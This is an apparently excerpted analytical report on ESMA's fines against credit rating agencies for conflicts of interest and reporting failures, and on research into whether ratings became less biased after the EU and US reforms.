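ESMA fined registered rating agencies about €18.0 million in ten cases between 2014 and June 2026. Three conflict-of-interest cases account for more than 60% of that total. In the two largest, a major shareholder of the agency also had a seat on the board of a company it rated. ESMA found that both agencies had broken the rules on such conflicts, but it did not find that either shareholder had influenced a rating.

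### The decisions since 2014

This table groups the cases on ESMA's list of enforcement actions by type of breach and adds the June 2026 fine on Moody's German agency.

| Type of breach | Agency and year | What ESMA found | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Fitch, 2019 | Rated companies that had one of its large shareholders on their boards | €5,132,500 |
| Conflicts of interest | Moody's, 2021 | Rated a company linked to a large shareholder and left out disclosures | €3,703,000 |
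| Conflicts of interest | Scope, 2024 | Broke rules on potential conflicts, internal controls and ancillary services | €2,197,500 |
| Handling of rating announcements | S&P, 2014 | Suggested by mistake that it had downgraded France | None |
| Handling of rating announcements | Fitch, 2016 | Gave Slovenia too little notice of a downgrade and leaked sovereign ratings | €1,380,000 |
| Handling of rating announcements | S&P, 2023 | Published ratings before the issuers had announced the securities | €1,110,000 |
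| Methodology | Scope, 2020 | Did not apply or revise its covered bond methodology properly | €640,000 |
| Records, disclosure and reporting | DBRS, 2015 | Had weak procedures, compliance and record-keeping | €30,000 |
| Records, disclosure and reporting | Moody's, 2017 | Presented ratings and disclosed methodologies incorrectly | €1,240,000 |
| Records, disclosure and reporting | Moody's, 2026 | Sent ESMA incomplete and incorrect data | €2,145,000 |
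| Use of ESMA's name | Modefinance, 2025 | Implied that ESMA approved of its ratings | €420,000 |
| Rating without registration | Danske Bank, 2018 | Issued ratings without authorisation | €495,000 |
| Rating without registration | Handelsbanken, Nordea, SEB and Swedbank, 2019 | Issued ratings without authorisation | None, after appeals |

ESMA's fines on registered agencies total €17,998,000, excluding the fine on Danske Bank, which had never registered. Moody's and Fitch paid about three quarters of the total. S&P paid €1.1 million, but its single US penalty for recordkeeping in 2024 was about as large as all of ESMA's fines combined.

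### The rules on shareholders

Clients' fees are not the only source of conflict at a rating agency. Its owners may also own or help to run companies that it rates, and an analyst might hesitate to downgrade a company if one of the agency's owners sits on its board. Since June 2013 the CRA Regulation has set two thresholds for such cases:

| Shareholder's stake in the agency | Link to the rated company | What the agency must do |
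|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | Owns 10% or more of it, or sits on its board | Issue no new rating. If a rating already exists, disclose the conflict at once and assess whether to change or withdraw the rating |
| 5% or more | Owns 5% or more of it, or sits on its board | Disclose the conflict |

For example, if an investor owns 12% of an agency and 6% of a carmaker, the agency may rate the carmaker's bonds as long as it discloses the link. If the investor joins the carmaker's board, the agency may not issue any new rating on the carmaker.

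These rules are fairly easy to enforce because a supervisor can check shareholdings and board seats against public records and does not have to show that anyone tried to influence an analyst.

### Fitch and the Renault ratings

From June 2013 to April 2018, one person indirectly owned 20% of Fitch's parent company, according to ESMA's *Public Notice* (2019). ESMA did not name the shareholder, but GlobalCapital's *Fitch fined over de Lacharrière conflict of interest* identified him as the French businessman Marc Ladreit de Lacharrière. He sat on the boards of the carmaker Renault, the supermarket group Casino and the Fondation Nationale des Sciences Politiques, the foundation behind the university Sciences Po.

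Fitch already rated all three when the 10% rule took effect, and it could keep those ratings if it followed the disclosure and review rules. But over the next two years, its Spanish agency issued eight new ratings on Renault's bonds and other debt, and its UK agency issued four on Casino's. ESMA fined the Spanish agency €1,125,000 and the UK agency €1,050,000 for these new ratings.

Fitch argued that these ratings were not really new, because a rating on a company's bond follows closely from the existing rating on the company. That is a reasonable description of how analysts rate ordinary bonds. ESMA replied that the regulation bans new "credit ratings" without distinguishing between ratings of companies and ratings of their debt. ESMA's reading also seems more sensible, because under Fitch's reading the agency could have kept rating everything Renault issued for as long as Fitch's shareholder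 stayed on Renault's board.

The FNSP case was about an existing rating. Fitch's French agency did not disclose the shareholder's board seat until January 2016, two and a half years after the rule took effect. Its UK agency also did not consider until January 2016 whether the conflict required it to change or withdraw the rating. The French agency argued that the foundation's board was unlike a company's and had little control over the foundation's activities. ESMA disagreed because the board dealt with the budget, acquisitions and the investment of spare funds. It fined the French agency €812,500 and the UK agency €495,000.

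The UK agency, which was responsible for the group's policies in the EU, paid another €1,650,000 for inadequate procedures and internal controls. Fitch had been relying on its shareholders to declare their own interests. It began checking one shareholder's declarations against its annual report in autumn 2015, and searched news services for other links from 2016. In the case of the Renault ratings, however, Fitch's compliance staff had his Renault seat on their list but had misread the rule.

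Reuters' *EU watchdog fines Fitch 5.13 million euros* (2019) described the total as a record. ESMA imposed the fines nearly six years after the first of the banned ratings, and by then the shareholder had given up his stake.

### Did the shareholder influence the ratings?

ESMA had to consider whether the breach harmed the quality of ratings, because the regulation raises the fine if it did. ESMA's *Decision of the Board of Supervisors* (2019) on Fitch's Spanish agency concluded that harm was "not established". Harm could not be shown by comparing the ratings Fitch gave with those it would have given if it had obeyed the rule, because it would then have given none.

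Fitch's credit officer reviewed the Renault ratings at the investigating officer's request and concluded that they were in line with Fitch's criteria and its ratings of other carmakers. Moody's and S&P had also rated Renault BBB-minus, and all three agencies had downgraded it at similar times. BBB-minus is the lowest investment grade, so even one notch of favouritism would have been valuable to Renault.

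The agreement between the agencies is fairly good evidence that the shareholder did not influence Fitch, because he was not a major owner of the other two. ESMA was not investigating whether Renault's fees influenced the rating, and the agreement is much weaker evidence that they did not, since all three agencies could have wanted its business.

An earlier case shows that Fitch's analysts and owners were not always kept apart. Central Banking's *Ratings agency fined €1.38 million by Esma for regulatory breaches* reported that senior analysts had told senior people at a parent company about rating actions on governments before Fitch announced them. The parent was Fimalac, de Lacharrière's holding company. WatersTechnology's *ESMA Fines Fitch for Ratings Rules Breaches* counted nine such email exchanges between December 2010 and June 2012, during the euro area's debt crisis, when investors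 could have made a great deal of money from advance notice of a downgrade. The emails don't show that the owner gave analysts instructions, but people who share such confidential information are probably on good terms.

The same 2016 decision covered a downgrade of Slovenia. Fitch had to give the government 12 hours to consider its reasons and respond, but it announced the downgrade about three hours after sending them, according to ESMA (2016). The government therefore had much less time to point out factual errors.

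### Moody's and Berkshire Hathaway

Moody's made much the same mistake as Fitch and wrote it into its procedures. It banned new ratings where a 10% shareholder created a conflict, but exempted any rating derived entirely from an existing one.

In March 2015 Moody's UK agency used this exemption to rate a £150 million bond from Northern Powergrid (Yorkshire), an electricity network company. The American conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway owned more than 10% of Moody's and had a seat on the network company's board. In its *Public Notice* on the case, ESMA rejected the exemption on the same grounds as in the Fitch decision.

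ESMA also found that Moody's had failed to make 278 disclosures required under the 5% rule between 2013 and 2017, affecting 101 rated companies and other borrowers. These omissions are weak evidence of bias, because a 5% shareholder usually has little influence over an individual analyst. But investors cannot take account of a conflict they do not know about, and the number of omissions over almost five years suggests that Moody's had no reliable way of finding such links.

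Moody's UK agency paid €2,735,000 of the total, and Moody's agencies in France, Germany, Italy and Spain paid the rest for missing disclosures. ESMA did not add the surcharge for harm to the quality of ratings when it calculated the fine for the Northern Powergrid rating. As in the Fitch case, it fined the agency for issuing a rating that the law prohibited, whether or not the rating was accurate.

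### Scope's two fines

Scope, a much smaller German agency, has paid two fines, for different kinds of breach. In March 2024 ESMA fined it €2,197,500 over its internal controls, procedures and administrative arrangements, potential conflicts of interest, and ancillary services. Ancillary services are products other than ratings, such as market forecasts. Selling them can create a conflict because it gives the agency another reason to keep the client happy. ESMA referred to "potential" conflicts in its summary of the case and did not mention a distorted rating or either of the shareholder thresholds.

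The earlier fine, €640,000 in June 2020 over its covered bond methodology, is the only one in the table for failing to apply a methodology properly. Requiring agencies to apply their methodologies systematically protects independence because an agency that can skip a step for some issuers can favour them without changing its published method.

Scope appealed and lost in December 2020. ESMA has since relied on the ruling in other cases, including against Moody's in 2026, when it cited the ruling to show that agencies must meet a high standard of care. It also cited the ruling to show that an agency can get a lower fine for reporting its own breach only if it tells ESMA quickly and completely and acknowledges that it may have broken the law.

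### Why negligence matters

ESMA fines agencies only for negligent or intentional breaches. The regulation does not define negligence, so ESMA has developed a test from EU case law. ESMA's *Decision of the Board of Supervisors* (2026) on Moody's German agency sets out the test. An agency is negligent if it fails to take the special care that the law expects of a professional firm and so does not foresee a breach that a well-informed and attentive firm would have foreseen. To find intention, ESMA needs objective evidence that the agency or its senior managers broke the rule deliberately. ESMA found negligence but not intention in both Fitch cases and in the 2021 and 2026 cases against Moody's.

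The Fitch case includes a breach without negligence. When Fitch upgraded Renault in November 2014, the analyst put the shareholder's board seat in the draft announcement, as the rules required. An editor apparently copied the first two pages into the publishing system and missed the disclosure on the third. Fitch found the omission in a routine check and corrected it about two months later. The investigating officer considered the omission negligent and proposed a fine of €375,000, but ESMA's Board of Supervisors disagreed and published only a notice.

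Negligence was also the deciding issue when Handelsbanken, Nordea, SEB and Swedbank appealed against their fines for issuing ratings without authorisation. The appeals removed all four fines. Danske Bank had committed the same breach, but ESMA's list still shows its fine of €495,000 and records no appeal.

### How ESMA calculates a fine

ESMA has little freedom to choose the size of a fine. The regulation sets a range for each type of breach, such as €500,000 to €750,000 for issuing a banned rating. The basic amount is at the lower end of the range for agencies with an annual turnover below €10 million, in the middle for those between €10 million and €50 million, and at the upper end for larger ones.

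ESMA then adjusts the basic amount for aggravating and mitigating factors. Each factor has a fixed coefficient, which ESMA applies separately to the basic amount before adding or subtracting the difference. A coefficient of 1.5, for example, adds half the basic amount. ESMA used a 2015 turnover of €15.54 million for Fitch's Spanish agency and calculated the fine for the eight Renault ratings as follows:

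| Step | Coefficient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Basic amount | | €625,000 |
| Repeated the breach seven times | 1.1 each time | + €437,500 |
| Breach lasted more than six months | 1.5 | + €312,500 |
| Took voluntary measures to prevent a recurrence | 0.6 | − €250,000 |
| Fine | | €1,125,000 |

The first banned rating therefore cost Fitch ten times as much as each of the next seven, which added €62,500 each. ESMA's discount for voluntary measures was rather generous, because it had sent Fitch an action plan with deadlines. It still counted the changes as voluntary because it had not formally ordered them and Fitch had already begun some of them.

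The fine would have been €750,000 higher if the breach had revealed systemic weaknesses, €625,000 higher if it had been intentional and €312,500 higher if it had harmed the quality of ratings. Fitch would have saved €375,000, a third of the fine, if it had reported the breach quickly and completely, but it told ESMA about the ratings only after supervisors had asked for information.

The fine was about 7.2% of the Spanish agency's revenue. The law caps fines at 20% of annual turnover, which would have been about €3.1 million. If an agency gained financially from the breach, the fine must be at least as large as the gain, even if that exceeds the cap. The fees for the Renault ratings were smaller than the fine, so this minimum did not apply.

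The cap matters much less for large agencies, because the basic amount stops rising once turnover passes €50 million. Moody's German agency had revenue of €185–190 million in 2025. For the same eight ratings and adjustments, its fine would have been €1.35 million, about 0.7% of revenue and a tenth of the Spanish agency's share. Even if it had broken the rule intentionally, harmed the quality of its ratings and met every other aggravating factor except repetition, the fine for one banned rating would have been €4.05 million, about 2% of revenue.

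The formula also sets the same fine, €825,000, for large agencies that have inadequate procedures for more than six months and then voluntarily fix them. Fitch paid this amount in 2019, as did Moody's UK agency in 2021 and its German agency in 2026. The fine did not rise with inflation, or because another part of the Moody's group had already paid it.

If a single act breaks several rules, ESMA imposes only the highest fine. In 2021 Moody's faced one fine of €825,000 for the exemption in its procedures and another for the bond it had rated under that exemption, but it had to pay only one.

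### Moody's false reports to ESMA

The June 2026 case concerned data reporting rather than a conflict of interest. EU agencies must send ESMA data whenever they issue or change a rating. The data feed the public European Rating Platform website and a public record of how well each agency's ratings have performed. Moody's German agency reported for all six of the group's agencies in the EU.

In April 2019 Moody's discovered that 6,639 ratings, about 1.2% of its outstanding ratings, were missing from the platform. The histories of ratings that did appear were missing 87,483 rating actions, about 5% of the total. Moody's did not tell ESMA until November, when it wrote only that "a number" of ratings were affected.

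Other errors were harder to spot. Moody's left some ratings out of the performance statistics by marking them as irrelevant, gave hundreds of rating actions the wrong default marker, and kept reporting 16 Russian ratings that it should have withdrawn under EU sanctions.

ESMA's system returned files listing the errors in each submission. Moody's computers downloaded and stored these files, but an internal audit in 2019 found that managers had resolved no errors for two years. The original design included automatic emails to warn staff of failed submissions, but Moody's never set them up. Moody's blamed its failure to correct the 2019 errors partly on limited resources and preparations for Brexit.

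Moody's handling of the performance statistics is more troubling. In 2019 ESMA pointed out 302 ratings that Moody's had wrongly excluded. Moody's then found another 2,400 with the same problem. After its compliance, legal and technology staff discussed the matter, it decided to limit its reply to the 302 ESMA had found. It did not tell ESMA about the rest until March 2024. ESMA still found only negligence, because it had no objective evidence that Moody's had intended to misreport its ratings.

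### Why accurate reports matter

ESMA (2026) acknowledged that the errors had not affected the ratings on Moody's own website, so investors who looked there saw the correct ratings. But supervisors use these reports to assess risks and look for suspicious patterns in rating actions, according to ESMA's *Public Notice* (2026). To check whether an agency delayed downgrading its best clients, for example, a supervisor would need the date of every downgrade.

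Even a few wrong markers can noticeably change an agency's record, because defaults are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 companies with the same rating default in a year. The true default rate is 2%, but if the agency fails to mark five of the defaults, the rate appears to be 1.5%. In 2022 ESMA found that Moody's had marked 404 rating actions as involving no default when there had been one. Such errors make ratings look more accurate than they were, although ESMA found no evidence that Moody's had benefited from its misreporting.

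Supervisors caught some of the errors by comparing the reports with other sources. In October 2019 they noticed two ratings on Moody's website that were missing from their own system. They could not establish the total number of errors. To correct a rating, Moody's had to cancel and resubmit it, which left no record of the original mistake, and Moody's said it could not reconstruct the number. For part of their 2022 review, the supervisors and Moody's agreed to examine a 10% sample of about 13,000 ratings.

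The fine was €2,145,000, a little over 1.1% of the German agency's annual revenue. Of this, €495,000 was for the misreporting and €1,650,000 was for the inadequate procedures and controls that had allowed it. The second amount was larger because the regulation sets a maximum basic amount of €75,000 for a reporting breach and €750,000 for a failure of procedures or controls.

In its 2023 case against S&P, ESMA had counted each misreported item as a separate repetition. In the Moody's case, each repetition added €7,500 to the fine, so counting the same way would have added almost €50 million for the 6,639 missing ratings alone and taken the fine past the 20% cap of about €37–38 million. ESMA decided that it could not reliably count individual errors, so it grouped the errors on the European Rating Platform into 13 types, which made 12 repetitions and added €90,000.

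This was a defensible way to deal with incomplete records, but it means that an agency with thousands of errors and no record of them can pay a smaller fine than it would if it had kept a full list.

Moody's accepted the findings and finished replacing its reporting system in September 2025. ESMA reduced the fine to reflect improvements in Moody's procedures and controls, but it gave no reduction for the reporting breaches because new errors had appeared in August and September 2025.

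### What the published decisions add

The SEC's summaries, which did not name agencies, also described a large agency with incomplete rating histories, but they did not give the number of missing ratings or explain how the agency had lost them. ESMA's decision on Moody's includes the number and the explanation, along with when staff learned of the problem and what they told ESMA. These details distinguish the technical fault at Moody's from its failure to disclose that fault.

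Because ESMA names the agencies it fines, outsiders can also follow an agency over time. ESMA fined Moody's in 2017, 2021 and 2026, Fitch in 2016 and 2019, and Scope in 2020 and 2024. Most of the breaches differed, but Moody's had inadequate procedures in both 2021 and 2026. ESMA also publishes its reasons, which can settle what a rule means. After the 2019 Fitch decision, no agency could reasonably believe that a rating on a new bond was exempt from the 10% rule, although Moody's had already made the same mistake by then.

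ESMA has published fuller decisions since 2018, but it still removes confidential information. It left out how much Fitch earned from the Renault ratings, so outsiders know that the fine was larger than the fees but not by how much.

Ten fines in about twelve years are too few to show how often agencies break the rules, or whether S&P, with its low total, has better controls than Moody's and Fitch. The lack of fines for harming the quality of ratings also does not show that such harm is rare, since ESMA could not find a workable comparison for the Renault ratings.

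The cases also reflect what is easiest to prove, since supervisors can use documents to establish a board seat, a missing disclosure or a late notice. Neither of the two largest cases tested whether an agency had favoured a client because of its fees, which is the main worry about the issuer-pays model. The SEC's 2022 order on S&P contains much better evidence about commercial pressure than ESMA's cases against Fitch and Moody's.

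### The UK regulator's 2026 review

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has supervised UK agencies since Brexit, under rules that still closely resemble the EU's. In May 2026 it published a review of how a sample of agencies monitor existing ratings, apply their methodologies and check their own work. The review is a useful comparison because the FCA examined files and procedures at several agencies, whether or not it suspected a breach.

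The clearest findings in the FCA's *Credit rating agencies multi-firm review* (2026) concern environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors, such as a company's exposure to climate policy or the quality of its board. Some agencies treated governance as an ESG factor in some cases and as part of ordinary credit analysis in others. A few had criteria for deciding when an ESG factor affected credit risk, while others relied more on analysts' judgement. Some agencies' internal documents did not make clear how much environmental and social factors had contributed to a rating decision.

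These are milder versions of two problems that ESMA and the SEC have found, uneven use of a methodology and poor records of the reasons for a rating. They matter for independence because an analyst who can decide case by case whether a factor counts has more room to reach the rating a client wants. The FCA did not report that any analyst had done so.

The FCA expects controls on the annual review of an existing rating to be at least as strong as those on a new one. It also expects agencies to report any error in a methodology or its application, even if no rating changes, and to tell their boards the full extent of the error. Moody's false reports to ESMA show why boards need this information. Its supervisory board heard in December 2019 that the process for reporting to ESMA needed improvement, yet an internal audit in 2022 still rated the group's regulatory reporting "Unsatisfactory".

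Outside the part on ESG factors, however, the review's "What we found" sections mostly describe what the FCA expects of agencies. The FCA did not name the agencies, say how many files it had read or count the failures. The review therefore supports ESMA's cases on inconsistent methods and poor documentation, but it does little to show how common weak monitoring is. The FCA said it might follow up with spot checks on particular rating actions and methodologies.

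## Whether ratings became less biased after the reforms

The large agencies seem to have rated companies and banks somewhat more harshly after the reforms. This is weak evidence that they became more independent, because an agency can lower all its ratings and still favour its best clients. The most direct test of commercial bias found that S&P became slightly more generous than its rivals after it lost business in 2011, when the SEC was already examining it every year. No study has isolated the effect of the examinations.

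### How researchers measure the quality of ratings

The simplest way to check ratings is to see which bonds default. A missed default is a bond that an agency rated investment grade and that defaulted soon afterwards, usually within a year. A false warning is a bond that the agency rated speculative and that did not default. Researchers also look at prices, because a bond's price should fall when a downgrade gives investors new information. Another method is to compare an agency's rating with a benchmark, such as another agency's rating of the same bond.

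Default counts can mislead, because an agency can trade one kind of error for the other. Suppose it rates 1,000 companies, of which 40 will default within a year:

| | Original ratings | Harsher ratings | Better analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies rated speculative | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| Defaults among them | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| Missed defaults | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| False warnings | 170 | 265 | 165 |

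The harsher agency has moved its dividing line so that another 100 companies, five of which will default, fall below it, but it has learned nothing new about any company. It misses half as many defaults but gives 95 more false warnings, whereas better analysis reduces both kinds of error.

Harsher ratings also don't remove favouritism. If an agency rates its biggest clients one notch above equally risky small ones and then lowers every rating by a notch, the big clients keep their advantage. In the equation from the first section, the agency has changed *a*, the general level of its ratings, but not *c*, the effect of the business at stake, on which independence depends.

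Price reactions are ambiguous too. Some investors must sell a bond that loses its investment grade, and their selling pushes the price down even if the downgrade contains no news. A reform that reduces forced selling would weaken the reaction to downgrades without making them less informative.

Comparing two agencies' ratings of the same bond avoids most of these problems, since the bond is equally risky whoever rates it. But the comparison shows only which agency is more generous, so it misses the bias if both favour the same client equally.

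### US company bonds after Dodd-Frank

The best-known study of the American reforms, *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015), examines whether the act made agencies more accurate or only more cautious. Caution seemed likely because an agency may face a lawsuit or an SEC case if it gives an investment-grade rating to a company that then fails, but will rarely face either for giving a junk rating to a company that survives.

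One study compared 26,625 rating announcements by Moody's, S&P and Fitch before and after the Dodd-Frank Act became law in July 2010. The announcements covered bonds of US companies outside finance and dated from January 2006 to May 2012. The comparison was statistically adjusted for each company's profits, debts, size and share price volatility.

They also looked separately at the industries where Fitch had the smallest market share. Becker and Milbourn had earlier found that Moody's and S&P gave higher and less accurate ratings where Fitch was a stronger competitor, apparently because a good reputation is worth less to an agency when rivals are taking its business. If agencies were protecting their reputations, they would therefore have become harsher mainly where Fitch was weak.

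| After Dodd-Frank | All industries | Industries where Fitch was weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a speculative rating | 1.19 times as high | 2.27 times as high |
| Odds of a false warning | 1.84 times as high | 8.21 times as high |
| Average change in bond price on a downgrade | −0.65%, from −1.02% | −0.40%, from −1.49% |
| Average change in share price on a downgrade | −1.25%, from −2.46% | Reaction smaller by 2.98 percentage points |

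A bond that had a 50% chance of a speculative rating before the reforms would have about a 54% chance after them, and a 50% chance of a false warning would rise to 65%. Investors' reactions to upgrades did not change significantly. Dimitrov and colleagues concluded that agencies were issuing some downgrades to protect themselves and that investors had learned to discount them. They warned that heavier penalties could make ratings less useful.

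### Did the law make ratings worse?

The study could detect the drawbacks of harsher ratings but not their main benefit, which would be fewer missed defaults. No bond in the sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, so the number of missed defaults could not fall.

Its false warnings are also weaker evidence of inaccurate ratings than they sound. If 1% of BB bonds default each year, 99 out of 100 BB ratings will count as false warnings even if all of them are accurate. With defaults this rare, "false warning" means little more than "speculative rating", and the first two rows of the table measure nearly the same thing. Dimitrov and colleagues recognised that their definition was strict, and they got similar results when they allowed two years for a default and counted only ratings of B-plus or lower. However, most bonds rated B-plus also survive two years.

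Before the adjustments, the average rating rose by about 0.7 of a notch after Dodd-Frank, and false warnings fell from 44.8% of announcements to 39.2%. Ratings look harsh only because the companies' finances improved even more than their ratings did. Agencies generally try to look past the business cycle, so their ratings would probably lag behind quarterly accounts in a recovery even without Dodd-Frank.

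The researchers' check gives some support to this explanation. They ran the same test around the 2001 recession and again found lower ratings and more false warnings afterwards. Dodd-Frank could not have caused those, although the Enron scandal may have made the agencies more cautious at about the same time. The 2001 test did not reproduce the weaker share price reaction or the link with Fitch's market share, so the case against Dodd-Frank depends heavily on these two results.

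*Regulating rating agencies* (Jones, Alsakka and colleagues, 2022) reports two objections by Bae, Kang and Wang to using Fitch's share as a measure of how much the other agencies value their reputations. Unobserved differences between industries may explain the link with Fitch's share, and the link disappears when the sample includes only unregulated industries. Utilities, for example, had the highest Fitch share in 2006 and may earn better ratings because regulators let them recover their costs from customers. This objection does not explain why the gap between industries changed after 2010, but it makes the change harder to interpret.

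The weaker price reactions could have several causes. The earlier period included the panic of 2008, when investors reacted sharply to all bad news. Dodd-Frank also required federal agencies to stop relying on ratings in their rules, which should eventually have reduced forced selling. Dimitrov and colleagues adjusted their share price test for the level and valuation of the stock market, and the result held where Fitch had a small market share.

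They also found that the extra harshness in those industries looked larger as they moved the starting date from July 2009, when the House received a first version of the bill, to December 2009 and then to July 2010. This would be expected if agencies were responding to the bill, but the economy was also recovering over the same months.

Even if the study is right about Dodd-Frank, it provides little evidence about the effect of inspection. Its data end in May 2012, a month before the SEC opened its Office of Credit Ratings and eight months after it published its first annual summary under the act. The results barely changed when the researchers counted the post-reform period from May 2011, when the SEC proposed detailed rules on the agencies' internal controls. The researchers attributed the effect mainly to the threat of penalties and lawsuits. That threat was still largely untested during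 the study period, since the SEC did not bring its first enforcement case against a major agency until 2015.

The agencies' caution may have harmed companies. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that low-rated companies, for which another downgrade would be expensive, cut their borrowing and investment after the act compared with similar unrated companies.

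### European banks under ESMA

Jones and colleagues did a similar study of 758 banks and other financial institutions in 27 EU countries from 2006 to mid-2016. They dated the new regime from July 2011, when ESMA took over supervision. This is a better date for studying inspection than the passage of Dodd-Frank, because the EU's first rules on conflicts of interest were already in force and the main change was who enforced them.

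After July 2011, the odds of a speculative rating were 1.36 times as high as before, and the odds of a false warning 1.47 times as high. After May 2013, when a further reform gave investors and issuers a right to sue agencies, these figures rose to 1.51 and 2.0. Before July 2011, the shares of listed banks fell by an average of 0.6% on bad rating news, including downgrades and warnings of possible downgrades, but afterwards they did not react. There was some evidence that upgrades became more informative, as they might if agencies took more care before granting them.

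The harshness did not vary with competition between agencies. Jones and colleagues therefore attributed it to fear of the regulator rather than concern for reputation, and noted that ESMA had been more willing than the SEC to impose fines. But ESMA did not fine a registered agency until 2015, and then only €30,000, so in 2011 the agencies could have been responding only to the prospect of fines.

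A more serious problem is that the study's main model gives each country a separate baseline for every calendar year. This removes the effects of national recessions well, but it means that the July 2011 estimate compares the second half of 2011 with the first. The euro area's debt crisis was getting worse in those months. Because the model uses the banks' annual accounts from an earlier period, an agency that noticed a bank's decline that autumn could wrongly appear to have become too harsh.

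The researchers got similar results when they dropped the yearly baselines, and when they left out Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain. These checks make the finding more credible, although the one without yearly baselines no longer accounts for the recessions. It seems fairly likely that agencies became more cautious about European banks, but it is much less clear how far ESMA was responsible.

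### Fewer third opinions

Ratings can also become less biased if issuers shop around less for them. *The Game Changer* (Huang, Svec and Wu, 2021) studied companies that already had ratings from Moody's and S&P and were deciding whether to buy a third, usually from Fitch.

A third rating could raise a bond's classification in a major bond index but could not lower it, because the index used the lower of two ratings or the middle of three. Suppose Moody's rates a bond Baa3, the lowest investment grade, and S&P rates it BB-plus, one notch lower. The bond counts as junk. If Fitch then rates it BBB-minus or higher, it becomes investment grade, and if Fitch rates it lower, it stays junk at BB-plus.

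After Dodd-Frank, companies near this boundary became less likely to seek a third rating. When Moody's and S&P disagreed about which side of the boundary a bond belonged on, Fitch's opinion also had much less effect on the interest rate investors demanded. According to its conference poster, *The Game Changer* examined 1,283 new bonds issued between 2006 and 2015 and used a control group of bonds outside the US regime. The control group makes this one of the stronger studies of the act, because a worldwide recovery would have affected both groups.

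The explanation they favour is that Dodd-Frank removed ratings from federal rules, which made an investment-grade rating less valuable and gave companies less reason to shop for one. This has little to do with inspection. Removing the reward for a generous rating may reduce shopping more dependably than examining agencies that have done nothing wrong.

*The Causes and Consequences of Split Credit Ratings*, by Ainsworth, Huang and Svec, also found that Dodd-Frank increased the share of bonds to which agencies gave different ratings. This could be a sign of greater independence, since agencies that copied each other or catered to the same client would tend to agree. It could also mean that one agency had become more cautious than another. In either case, disagreement raises borrowing costs.

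### Whether investors still suspect inflated ratings

Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of regulatory changes on rating behaviour*, used interest rates on European asset-backed securities to infer whether investors suspected two practices, which they call shopping and catering. Shopping means that an issuer hides an unfavourable rating, so investors who suspect it should demand more interest on a security with only one published rating. If they suspect catering, in which agencies adjust their opinions to suit the issuer, they should demand more when the published ratings are identical.

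Across 12,469 tranches issued in seven countries between 1998 and 2018, investors' suspicions of catering and shopping both seemed to affect prices. The extra interest that investors demanded over a benchmark rate was about 15% higher when ratings agreed, and 37% lower for tranches with three ratings than for tranches with one. Karimov and colleagues then compared 1998–2007 with 2014–2018. In the later period, identical ratings no longer had a statistically detectable effect on the interest investors demanded, but investors still accepted less interest on tranches with three ratings. They concluded that the EU's rules had ended catering but had done less to reduce shopping.

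That conclusion is too strong for the safest securities. In a separate analysis of AAA tranches, both the number of ratings and the agreement between them still affected interest rates after the reforms. These tranches made up 39% of the sample, and generous AAA ratings had caused much of the damage in the crisis.

The study also measures suspicion of the practice, which can fade while the practice continues. It has no comparison group that was exempt from the rules, and the market it describes had shrunk sharply and changed in other ways. Owlett and Yu, whom Karimov and colleagues cite, found the same pattern of less catering but continued shopping in 622 tranches of American CDOs issued between 2009 and 2013. The EU's rules are unlikely to explain the American change, so chastened agencies and warier investors may account for some of the European change as well.

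It is easier to explain why ratings shopping has persisted. Since 2013 the EU has required at least two ratings for structured finance, but an issuer can still consult three agencies and withhold the lowest rating. In the earlier example of three honest agencies, the highest rating was two-thirds of a notch too high on average. If the issuer must publish two ratings and chooses the highest two, their average is one-third of a notch too high. An investor who relies on the lower of those two faces no bias on average, because it is the middle rating of the three.

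This protection weakens as more agencies enter the market. If five honest agencies give opinions and the issuer publishes only the two highest, even the lower of those is about half a notch too high on average.

### What S&P did after losing business

Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, came closest to measuring how the business at stake affects ratings. They studied what followed the averaging episode that led to the SEC's 2015 orders against S&P. In July 2011 S&P withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs deal, which then took weeks to revive. For more than a year no arranger hired S&P to rate "fusion" deals, which combine a few large commercial mortgages with many small ones.

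S&P therefore had a sudden reason to please issuers that was unrelated to how risky later deals were. Because these securities usually have at least two ratings, Baghai and Becker could compare S&P's rating of a tranche with Moody's or Fitch's. Their sample covered 153 fusion deals from 2008 to 2014.

Before July 2011, S&P had agreed with the other two agencies on every tranche they had rated together. Afterwards its ratings were about 0.09 of a notch higher than theirs on average, equivalent to rating one tranche in eleven a notch higher. Agencies rarely disagree about the safest tranches, and when the researchers excluded those that every agency had rated AAA, the gap grew to about 0.22 of a notch.

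S&P did not become more generous towards other kinds of commercial mortgage securities, where it had kept its position, so it probably had not simply become more optimistic about commercial property.

The gap was 0.14 of a notch for issuers with a large market share, and too small to distinguish from zero for the others. Baghai and Becker took this as a sign that S&P favoured its most important clients. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the estimate for smaller issuers is imprecise and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

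S&P won back some of the business. Its share of fusion deals, relative to its rivals, was down by about 70 percentage points while it was shut out, and by about 43 points after it published new criteria in September 2012. In *Reputations and credit ratings*, the published version of the study, Baghai and Becker (2020) also concluded that S&P had eased its standards compared with other agencies and that this coincided with a partial recovery in its business. S&P may also have cut its fees or offered better terms, so the ratings were not necessarily what brought clients back.

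S&P could reply that its new criteria were more accurate and its rivals were too strict. Defaults would be the natural test, but none of the deals from after July 2011 had defaulted when the 2016 draft appeared. Baghai and Becker thought this reply implausible, since Moody's and Fitch would have had to become too strict in exactly the segment that had rejected S&P, and only after the rejection.

A better defence of S&P is that issuers chose when to hire it. Agencies privately tell an issuer how much protection each tranche needs before the issuer decides which of them to hire. An issuer that no longer needed a rating from S&P would hire it mainly when it required less protection, so S&P's published ratings would look lenient even if its standards had not changed. The result for investors would be much the same, but the fault would lie with issuers shopping for ratings rather than with S&P's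 analysts.

S&P therefore seems to have rated slightly more generously than its rivals while using its Great Depression study to appear strict. Some market participants called its new criteria lenient at the time.

A tenth of a notch is a small bias, and Baghai and Becker acknowledged the optimistic reading that commercial interests affect ratings only modestly. But their method measures only how far S&P's ratings moved away from those of Moody's and Fitch, so it would not detect favouritism that all three agencies showed to the same arrangers.

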